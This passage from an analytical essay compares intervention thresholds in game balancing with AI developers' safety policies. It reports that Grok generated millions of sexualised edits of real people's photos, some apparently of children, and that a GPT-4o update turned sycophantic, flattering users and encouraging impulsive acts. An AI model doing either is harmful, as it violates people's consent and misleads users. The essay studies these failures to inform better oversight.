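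During that time, Blizzard repeatedly weakened some characters and strengthened others, according to Parrish. This had worked against earlier dominant strategies, but GOATS survived. Blizzard was reluctant to go further and fix the number of players in each role. In 2018 the game's director, Jeff Kaplan, said that this would "hurt the spirit of the game", according to Kotaku Australia. Some players felt that, having paid for the game, they should be able to play it however they liked. This is a fear of a false alarm, in which the publisher takes a freedom away from everyone to solve a problem that might have passed.

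Some of the delay was also practical. Blizzard said it had been working on the role lock for more than a year, according to Engadget's *Overwatch League's latest big change is great for viewers* (2019). Over.gg relayed a report that the league heard about the role lock in early June and that the start date for the change had slipped several times. Ordinary players got a trial version on August 13 and the full version on September 1, according to PC Gamer.

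The wait hurt the league's reputation. Critics panned professional Overwatch throughout 2019 because of GOATS (Win.gg, 2019), and Parrish describes fans and players as angry about repetitive matches. PC Gamer's *Forced role lock is the dramatic change Overwatch League needed* (2019) reports that people had begun to question the league's future, although the departure of Nate Nanzer, who ran it, also contributed to the doubts. These complaints are a poor measure of how many viewers or players left.

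The harm that Kaplan had feared did not seem to occur once the role lock was in place. About a month later, Kotaku Australia called the effects uniformly positive. That is one publication's early verdict, but it suggests that Blizzard had overestimated the harm the change would do.

GOATS might not have lasted even without the lock. Kaplan said that changes to individual characters were already shifting the metagame, and denied that the lock targeted any one strategy. Two teams, the Shanghai Dragons and the Chengdu Hunters, often played something else. Line-ups with three damage dealers, one of the alternatives players had found, had also become more popular during the season, but the lock was a blunt measure and prohibited them along with GOATS.

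### Grok and sexualised images of real people

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. X users can address Grok in a reply to someone else's post, and it answers in public. In May 2025, Newcombe described users replying to photos of women with the request "remove her clothes", and Grok posting altered versions that showed the women in underwear or bikinis. Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had noticed the practice, and the news site 404 Media reported it. According to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, Grok was refusing such requests on images posted after May 7, so xAI seems to have reacted within days.

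The problem returned in December on a far larger scale. Harrison Dupré's *Live Coverage* (2026) gives a day-by-day timeline. On December 24, Musk announced a feature that let users edit images on X without the poster's permission. Requests to undress women and girls spread quickly between December 28 and 31. On December 31, Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature surged.

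In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women.

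The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a higher estimate. It classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images from an eleven-day period as sexualised, according to The Decoder. That share of all 4.6 million images from the period is about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because this estimate is based on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

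The centre counted people in swimwear as sexualised, and did not look at the original photos or establish who had consented (Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). Some of the 3 million images may therefore have harmed nobody. But these counts also leave out images that people made privately on Grok's own app and website. The researcher Genevieve Oh separately estimated that Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January (Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026)). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with daily averages of 200,000 in Conger and colleagues' count and 273,000 in the centre's.

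X first restricted the feature on January 8, eight days after the surge began, by limiting Grok's image generation on the network to paying users. This reduced the number of images considerably, but subscribers could still undress people in images. On January 14, fourteen days after the surge began, X blocked the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, and Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block covered subscribers too.

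The restrictions worked on X itself. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of Grok's images in the last week of December and in fewer than 10 percent on January 13 and 14. But the restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, which continued to produce more explicit images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still hosted such material. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users stated that the subject had not consented. Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation in January but was only starting to decide in October whether X had broken the law.

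xAI gave little explanation at the time. A post by the Grok account on January 1 described "isolated cases" involving minors and said that improvements to the safeguards were under way (Kotaku (2026)). But this was the chatbot's reply to a user. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology* (2026) found that a widely quoted apology from Grok had also come from a user's request, while the company itself had been silent for days. On January 3, X placed the responsibility on its users, with a warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Jamaica Gleaner (2026)). When X announced the second restriction, it said that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

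By the cost model, this was clearly a miss. By January 2, French prosecutors had promised to investigate and the Indian government had demanded action. The images were public, and xAI had dealt with the same misuse in May. Switching off image editing on X would have taken away a feature that was nine days old, and xAI could have restored it at any time. The harm was much harder to reverse, because people can copy and repost an image even after X deletes it. The people in the photos also had no practical counterplay, since they could not stop strangers from editing pictures they had already posted.

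When a measure has few downsides and can be reversed, and the harm it could prevent is lasting, the threshold for acting is very low. The evidence on January 2 was far above it. Wizards could learn whether players would adapt by waiting to act on Badgermole Cub, but X had little left to learn about whether the images were harmful. If Grok produced sexualised images at a steady rate, it made between 1 million and 1.6 million more in the six days until the first restriction, depending on which estimate is right.

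X's interests may have differed from those of the people in the photos. On January 6 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images. A company that weighs lost traffic but ignores harm to people who never used its chatbot will set a much higher threshold for intervening than one that weighs both. There is no public evidence that X or xAI reasoned this way, but any steward that profits from the component it is judging has the same incentive.

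## Setting thresholds before trouble starts

A company that publishes its thresholds early will find it harder to raise them later to protect a profitable product, because outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did. Riot Games published thresholds for *League of Legends* in 2019. Its designers had followed a rough rule of balancing the game for players ranked platinum or above, about the top 10 percent, but Riot acknowledged that they also made changes for other reasons. It replaced the rule with the Champion Balance Framework, a set of numerical limits, and invited players to use it to hold the balance team accountable.

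### Riot's limits for four groups of players

The 2019 framework had separate limits for each group:

| Group | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Average: everyone below the top 10% | Win rate above 54.5%, or above a lower limit (down to 52.5%) if players often ban the champion | Win rate below 49% |
| Skilled: the top 10%, except the elite | Win rate above 54%, or above a lower limit (down to 52%) if players often ban the champion | Win rate below 49% |
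| Elite: the top 0.1% | Ban rate above 45% | Presence below 5% |
| Professional: five leading leagues | Presence of 90% in one patch, or 80% in consecutive patches | Presence below 5% |

Riot considers a champion too strong if it crosses the upper limit for any group, but too weak only if it falls below the lower limit for all four. A champion that dominates one group's matches makes them less fair, even if it is ordinary for everyone else. Weakness in one group does much less harm, since those players can pick another champion. Riot is content, for example, for Amumu to do well among average players and rarely appear in professional matches.

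Under the "any group" rule, each added limit raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless champion had an independent 2 percent chance of crossing each of four limits by luck, it would have a nearly 8 percent chance of crossing at least one.

For average players, the upper limit on a champion's win rate depends on how often people ban the champion. The limit is 54.5 percent for champions with no more than the average ban rate, which was about 7 percent in 2019, and 52.5 percent at five times that rate, or 35 percent. Riot gives only these two points. If the limit falls in a straight line between them, it drops by one percentage point for every 14 points of ban rate, so a champion that wins 54 percent of its matches would be acceptable at a ban rate of 10 percent and too strong at 20 percent.

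Riot treats frequent bans as further evidence that a champion is strong. Bans also show which champions people dislike facing, so the sliding limit gives dislike some weight, but not enough to decide the matter. A champion that wins half its matches stays under the limit for average players even if a third of them ban it. Win rates and ban rates do conflict in practice. In its notes for a 2025 patch, reproduced in League of Graphs' *Patch 25.19 overview*, Riot called the champion Mel "statistically very weak" despite a rather high ban rate.

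Some of Riot's choices about what to measure are choices about fairness. Riot ignores how much players improve at a champion with practice, because it doesn't want to punish them for time spent learning. It ignores play rate except at the highest levels, since some champions are popular however well they perform. It also pools data from the whole world, so a champion could dominate in one region without crossing any limit. Riot accepts this because players elsewhere would find changes made for one region hard to understand.

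New and redesigned champions are exempt from the usual limits for about a month, while people learn to play with and against them. Riot instead sets expectations for how strong such a champion should be at release and how quickly its results should improve. The 2019 World Championship showed the risk of leaving such a champion alone. Riot had redesigned Pantheon so soon before the tournament that professionals had used the new version for less than one patch, and teams picked or banned him in every match. Riot now keeps a new or redesigned champion out of international tournaments until all four leading regions have allowed it in their playoffs.

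### What Riot changed after a year

Riot Games revised the limits in 2020, after seeing the effects of the first set. Designers had been buffing champions slightly more often than they nerfed them, which slowly makes the whole roster stronger. The gap widened after the 2019 World Championship because professional play had stopped for the season, so no champions were crossing the professional limits and Riot made fewer nerfs.

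In response, Riot lowered the upper limits for average and skilled players by half a point. If the drop was the same at every ban rate, the limit at a 21 percent ban rate became 53 percent. Riot also added a rule that when more than half of its champion changes are buffs, designers consider nerfing the leading champion in each position, in both skilled and professional play, even if that champion is within every limit. Riot nerfed Ornn and Kalista, among others, under the new rules.

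The elite limit mostly identified champions that had already crossed the professional limit, so it did little for elite players. Riot enlarged the elite group from the top 0.1 percent of players to the top 0.5 percent, so it had enough matches to use win rates as well as bans. The new limit led Riot to nerf Graves before he became a leading champion in professional play.

Riot raised the limits for professional play to a presence of 95 percent in one patch or 85 percent over two. The stricter limits had led to many nerfs that frustrated other players, and professional matches had not become varied enough to justify them. Riot kept the original limits of 90 and 80 percent for the World Championship and one other international tournament. In each pair, the higher limit covers a sudden spike and the lower one covers a smaller problem that persists.

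Fewer champions crossed the limits in 2020 than in 2019. This is weak evidence that the game improved, because a company that nerfs whatever crosses a line will usually see fewer champions across it, whether or not people enjoy their matches more. Riot noticed a new problem with champions just inside the limits, such as Ezreal and Katarina, which were winning 52 to 53 percent of their matches and were picked or banned very often. It considered lowering the limits again but decided to work on champion variety and the items champions use.

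Riot does not appear to have published a full set of limits since 2020, but its designers still consider different skill levels separately. In a 2025 patch, they weakened LeBlanc for most players while trying to keep her useful to the best ones, according to LoLNow's *Patch Notes*.

### Wild Rift's emergency level

Riot Games has a separate threshold for emergency fixes in *Wild Rift*, its mobile version of the game. It considers a fix outside the normal patch schedule for any champion that wins more than 56 percent of its matches "across the board". A problem confined to one group of players gets an ordinary nerf. In Riot's example, Master Yi would probably receive one if he won 56 percent of matches among average players but fewer than half among better ones.

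The designers describe their numbers as guidelines and give examples of ignoring them. They would probably weaken Evelynn if she won 54 percent of her matches in the middle position and 5 percent of players chose her there. They would probably leave Jarvan IV alone even if he won 55 percent as a support, because in the example only 0.01 percent of players use him that way, so hardly anyone would encounter him.

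### Why a threshold should start a review

Riot uses its limits to decide which champions need attention, but it says there is "no definitive framework" for how to change them. Designers cannot tell from a 55 percent win rate whether a champion deals too much damage, survives too long or benefits from an item that is too strong.

Riot's attempts to strengthen Kha'Zix, an assassin who hunts isolated enemies, show why designers need to think about the remedy separately from the threshold. Before the 2018 World Championship, Riot made one of his attacks slow opponents more. This made him too strong, and good at running away and protecting teammates, which is the opposite of what an assassin is for. In 2020 Riot increased his damage against isolated enemies instead. He again became too strong and Riot had to weaken him, but this time he still played like an assassin. Both changes raised his win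 rate, so the designers could not have used a win-rate limit to decide which was better.

Limits on individual champions can also miss a problem that lies elsewhere, such as in an item. At the 2017 World Championship, two years before the framework, professionals discovered that the item Ardent Censer was stronger than anyone had realised. Almost every team adopted the same plan of protecting one damage dealer until late in the match. Nerfing the champions who carried the item would have left the item itself just as strong. For this reason Riot also sets targets for the whole roster. In 2020 it wanted 45 percent of champions to have a presence of at least 5 percent at the World Championship, up from 41 percent the year before.

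An automatic remedy would at least be fast and leave a steward no excuse for delay. It may be worthwhile when the harm is severe and the remedy is easy to undo. In other cases, a review takes little time and can prevent a clumsy fix.

### Published limits and case-by-case judgement

Wizards of the Coast cites win rates and play rates when it explains its decisions on *Magic: The Gathering*, but it publishes no fixed limit. Its 2026 decisions would be hard to reproduce with a fixed limit. In August it banned Badgermole Cub but spared Eldrazi Trudge, whose higher win rate came from a single tournament. A published limit would have had to include a duration, as Riot's limits for professional play do, and probably different levels for different formats.

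Riot's main argument for fixed limits is that players find inconsistency more frustrating than any single imbalance. When Riot weakens a player's favourite champion, the player can look up the limit and see that the same rule applies to other players' favourites. Riot reported in 2020 that players had started citing the framework when they argued about particular changes. By contrast, Magic players can dispute Wizards' reasons but cannot show that Wizards broke its own rule.

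Fixed limits have drawbacks too. They apply only to what the steward thought of measuring, and Riot had to revise some of its own within a year. People can also try to influence the numbers. League players could campaign to ban a champion they hate, which would lower its win-rate limit by as much as two points. The steward can also be tempted to adjust a component until it is just under the limit and then declare the problem solved.

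A steward can partly address this by publishing a limit while keeping the right to act below it, as Riot does. The steward then commits to paying attention to any problem above the limit without promising that anything below it is safe. This works less well if the steward often makes exceptions above the limit, because players can no longer tell what it has committed to.

### AI developers' thresholds

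Several AI developers have published thresholds, but most of these concern a model's capabilities and are meant to apply before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compared twelve companies' policies. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine had conditions for halting a planned deployment. The most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

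OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model is Critical if it could create a new kind of severe threat. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

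In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework behind the rating, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August. The new rules may be stricter, but outsiders can less easily hold a company to a threshold that changes just as its models reach it.

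Google DeepMind builds its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, a designated group inside the company must approve a written argument that a model is safe before the company can deploy it widely. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

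Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists four thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Two concern chemical and biological weapons. Another covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sensitive assets to carry out damaging sabotage. This threshold is unusual because it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do.

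Anthropic's fourth threshold, for automated research, shows how hard it is to define a level in advance. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold gain. Double speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 the company decided that progress would not count if it stayed at its usual speed only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere, and noted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

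### What the thresholds require after release

Anthropic's main duty for models already in use is to reassess their risks. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and explain whether their benefits justify those risks. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. Anthropic also promises to keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now. But it doesn't specify a level of risk or harm at which it must withdraw a deployed model.

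OpenAI wrote a separate document for deployed models, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with American and European law in mind. It, too, sets out duties to investigate and reassess. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a plan for investigating incidents that automated monitoring, employees or users report. OpenAI must also consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if later training changes what the model can do.

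The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offers a reason to worry less about this gap. It argues that misuse of a hosted model is relatively low-stakes because small-scale misuse will probably come to light first, and the developer can then withdraw the model. But that depends on the developer being willing to act. X could see what Grok was producing in public, yet took eight days to impose its first restriction.

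The thresholds also cover subjects that are poorly suited to catching distortion. A model could double the submissions to a conference and overwhelm its reviewers without crossing any of the thresholds above, because no weapon, cyberattack or automated AI laboratory would be involved. xAI had published a policy with numerical thresholds before the surge in Grok images, but METR describes the policy's subjects as malicious use, including weapons, and loss of control. Cohere's policy does cover child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, but METR does not count Cohere among the nine companies with capability thresholds.

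OpenAI's thresholds once covered persuasion, a risk closer to distortion. In April 2025 it moved the risk to its terms of service and to monitoring after release (Fortune, 2025). Monitoring at least shows what people are doing with the model, but without a stated level nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much misuse would lead to a change. Google instead added a level for "harmful manipulation". It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Because this level still depends on what a model could do if misused, it would not cover a chatbot that made millions of people's writing more alike without anyone intending it.

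### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

A published threshold constrains a steward only as long as the steward keeps it. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this commitment, and PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

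In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the commitment. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

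Anthropic's policy still includes two conditional promises to delay, both for models that could automate AI research. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead of everyone else. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic may pause in other cases, but the policy does not require it to.

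Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Riot also loosened a published limit, for professional play, but it had a year of results showing that the old limit caused many unpopular nerfs for little gain in variety. Anthropic acted instead on a prediction about its rivals. Its reasoning may still be correct, because a pause protects nobody if it only moves users to a more dangerous model. But almost any company in a competitive market could make the same argument about almost any threshold. As a partial check, Anthropic's policy requires both its board and an independent trust to approve any risk report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

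Anthropic has since shown that a company can delay a model without a binding commitment. In November 2026, its chief executive announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) describe a delay to training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's recent steps as voluntary and calls for laws based on similar principles. The delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January, and only Anthropic can decide whether it is satisfied. The delay also did not affect models that people were already using.

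### An illustrative trigger table for a chatbot

A developer could use Riot's method for harms that appear after release. The table below illustrates this for a hypothetical chatbot. Its levels are invented, and a real developer would have to derive them from the consequences of acting too early and too late, and from measurements taken before launch.

| Measure | Group affected | Level for review | Level for immediate action |
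|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed sexualised edits of real people's photos without consent | People in the photos | 1 case | 10 cases in a day, or 1 case showing a child |
| Extra time spent checking whether the chatbot wrote students' work | Teachers, counted separately by number of students | 4 hours a week in one month, or 2 hours a week in two consecutive months | None |
| Submissions whose authors disclose using the chatbot | Reviewers at conferences and journals | 20% of submissions, if waiting times have also risen by a quarter | 50% of submissions, if the institution has stopped accepting new work |
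| Effective number of ideas in answers to a fixed set of questions | Readers and other writers | 20% below the previous version | None |
| Harmless medical questions that a filter blocks | Nurses and patients | 2% | 10% |

Crossing a review level means someone must investigate and publish a decision, which may be to do nothing. Crossing an immediate level means the developer must limit the harm the same day, with whatever measure is easiest to undo, and investigate afterwards. Two rows have no immediate level because the harm builds slowly and a few weeks' delay would add little to it. The last row covers harm from the developer's own precautions, so immediate action there means loosening the filter.

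As in Riot's framework, one group is enough to trigger a review. Suppose a fifth of teachers have many students and spend an extra 2.5 hours a week on checking, while the rest have few and spend an extra 15 minutes. The average is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.7 hours, which looks harmless. But if the figures stay the same for a second month, the teachers with many students will have crossed their limit, and the developer must investigate.

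Complaints could lower the threshold for intervening, as bans do in League. The developer might set the two-month level for teachers at 2 hours for the usual rate of complaints and lower it in a straight line to 1 hour at five times that rate. At three times the usual rate, the level would be 1.5 hours. An organised campaign could inflate the number of complaints, so complaints alone should not trigger anything in this row, just as frequent bans alone do not make a weak champion count as too strong for average players.

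Riot's one-month exemption for new champions is more dangerous to copy. It makes sense for the teachers' row, because schools need time to adjust and early figures may exaggerate the lasting burden. For the row on photos, it would remove protection when people most need it. Grok's image-editing feature was a week old when the surge began and three weeks old when X blocked such edits of real people, so a one-month exemption would have covered that entire period.

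## How much evidence to require

A deck or champion can cross a win-rate limit by luck. A deck with no advantage has about an 18 percent chance of winning at least 55 of its first 100 matches. A steward that acts on 100 matches will therefore weaken many harmless decks, while one that waits for 10,000 may leave a real problem unfixed in the meantime.

### How many matches a fixed test needs

Suppose a deck's true non-mirror win rate is either 50 percent, which is harmless, or 55 percent, which is too strong. If the steward accepts a 5 percent risk of flagging a harmless deck and the same risk of clearing one that is too strong, it needs about 1,080 matches and should flag the deck if the deck wins at least 567 of them (52.5 percent).

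A harmless deck wins 540 of 1,080 matches on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 16.4 wins. The cut-off of 567 is 1.645 standard deviations above 540, and a harmless deck reaches it by luck only 5 percent of the time. A deck with a 55 percent win rate wins 594 matches on average, which is about the same distance above the cut-off.

Halving the gap between two win rates roughly quadruples the number of matches needed to tell them apart. Telling 52.5 percent from 50 takes about 4,320 matches, while telling 65 percent from 50 takes only about 115. A few hundred matches at one Pro Tour would therefore be enough to rule out luck as the explanation for Eldrazi Trudge's 65 percent, but not to tell whether the deck was strong or whether strong players had brought it against opponents who had never seen it.

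### Wald's sequential test

A steward that uses a test with a fixed number of matches must wait until the last match to decide. If it checks the results at ten evenly spaced points along the way and acts the first time they pass the usual 5 percent level, its risk of a false alarm rises to about one in six. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that allows a check after every match.

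The steward keeps a score, which starts at 1 and measures how many times better the results fit a deck that wins 55 percent of its matches than one that wins 50 percent. The steward multiplies the score by 1.1 (0.55 ÷ 0.50) after each win and by 0.9 (0.45 ÷ 0.50) after each loss. If the score reaches 19, the steward flags the deck. If the score falls to 1/19, the steward clears the deck. Otherwise the steward waits for another match. The upper threshold, 19, is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, the chance of flagging a strong deck divided by the chance of flagging a harmless one.

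If the deck has won 165 of 300 matches, the score is about 4.5, so the steward keeps watching. If it had won 173, the score would be about 22, and the steward would already have flagged the deck.

If the true rate is 55 percent, the test takes about 530 matches on average, half as many as the fixed test needs. This figure comes from the natural logarithm of the score, which rises by an average of about 0.0050 per match. The logarithm finishes at 2.94 in 95 percent of tests and at −2.94 in the rest, for an average of 2.65, and 2.65 ÷ 0.0050 is 530. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same two risks needs fewer matches on average at either of the two rates.

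Tests run much longer for a deck with a true rate of 52.5 percent, halfway between the two. They take about 860 matches on average, and the steward may then flag the deck or clear it. The test also assumes that the win rate stays the same, but it can change as opponents learn. A good record from last month can hide a sudden change, which matters for an AI model that its developer updates often. E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954. In one version, the steward resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so new failures don't first have to cancel out a long run of old successes.

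### Watching 148 champions at once

A low risk of error for each champion still produces regular false flags across a roster. If all 148 champions in League's 2020 roster were fine and each had a 1 percent chance of a false flag, a review would flag about 1.5 champions on average, and 77 percent of reviews would flag at least one. If one champion was too strong and the test caught it, the false flags would still outnumber the true one on average.

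Riot could use a stricter test for each champion. To keep the chance of any false flag in a review below 5 percent, it would have to limit the risk to about 0.03 percent per champion, and the fixed test would grow from 1,080 matches to about 2,540. Retesting only the flagged champions on new matches would take fewer matches overall. Requiring two flags in a row cuts the expected number of false flags per review from 1.5 to 0.015, or about one in every 68 reviews. However, a second test reduces only the false flags caused by luck. If a champion wins because unusually devoted players choose it, both tests will flag it.

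Ordinary League players together play so many matches that luck hardly matters. Luck is a bigger problem for an AI developer that compares two versions of a model on many small tests. If the developer checks 50 behaviours in 20 languages, it makes 1,000 comparisons and should expect ten false flags at the 1 percent significance level, even if the versions are identical.

### Expert choices where matches are few

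In professional League, Riot Games sees at most about 200 matches on one patch, far too few for these tests. If teams pick a champion of exactly average strength in 60 of those matches, it could easily win from 37 to 63 percent of them. Riot instead uses presence, which draws on more evidence. Each match contains ten picks and ten bans, so 200 matches contain 4,000 choices by people whose careers depend on choosing well. Teams also base these choices on practice matches that never appear in tournament results.

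Riot Games at first applied the same reasoning to its elite group, whose choices it said "can be trusted as accurate representations of power level". That trust was partly misplaced. In Dot Esports' *Riot is changing its criteria for how League champs are considered overpowered*, lead gameplay designer Mark Yetter explains that ban rates identified strong champions who were popular and frustrating, but missed strong champions in classes that players seldom ban. Experts can also be slow to recognize a strong option. Riot changed Ardent Censer at the start of the 2017 season, months before professionals built their World Championship plans around it. When experts all choose something, it is probably strong, but a steward can't assume that what they ignore is weak.

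### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. A large amount of user data conflicted with the judgment of a small group of expert testers, and OpenAI followed the data. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

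OpenAI makes such updates partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI had changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

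OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made the model agree with users more. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

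Before launch, OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new version and the company compares their ratings and behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it.

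OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model in sessions it calls "vibe checks", and some of these testers reported that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says the checks did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a clearer warning. Three of the employees recalled that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. The same version had done best in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

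A few experts had misgivings about an update with good test results, and OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold it back. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the experts (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

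OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. It dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had been too flattering. Comparison with the April version had therefore made the March version look acceptable. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

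### Why more of the same data would not have helped

OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people approved of the new version. If 55 percent of users preferred its answers, about 1,080 comparisons would be enough to show that the preference was real, and a million would measure it to within a tenth of a percentage point. But neither sample would show whether people liked the answers because they were better or because they were flattering, since a larger sample reduces random error but not the error that comes from measuring the wrong thing.

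In a later comparison, people slightly preferred the model they more often marked as sycophantic. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, had 490 people hold 850 conversations on personal topics with both models, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, with the rest tied. They marked GPT-4o as sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 2 percent.

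This is weak evidence of a preference for GPT-4o, although Surge AI calls the preference clear. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 53 percent of roughly 770 comparisons. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. The difference in sycophancy is much too large to be due to chance. A company that chose between the models by approval would have had at most a slight reason to choose the more sycophantic one.

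OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as putting the same question to a model twice, with the user expressing opposite opinions, and counting how often the answer changes to agree with the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Measuring by topic is also useful. In a 2026 study that Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships, well above the rates for other subjects.

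### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities. In its longer account, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to run an early trial with volunteers in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

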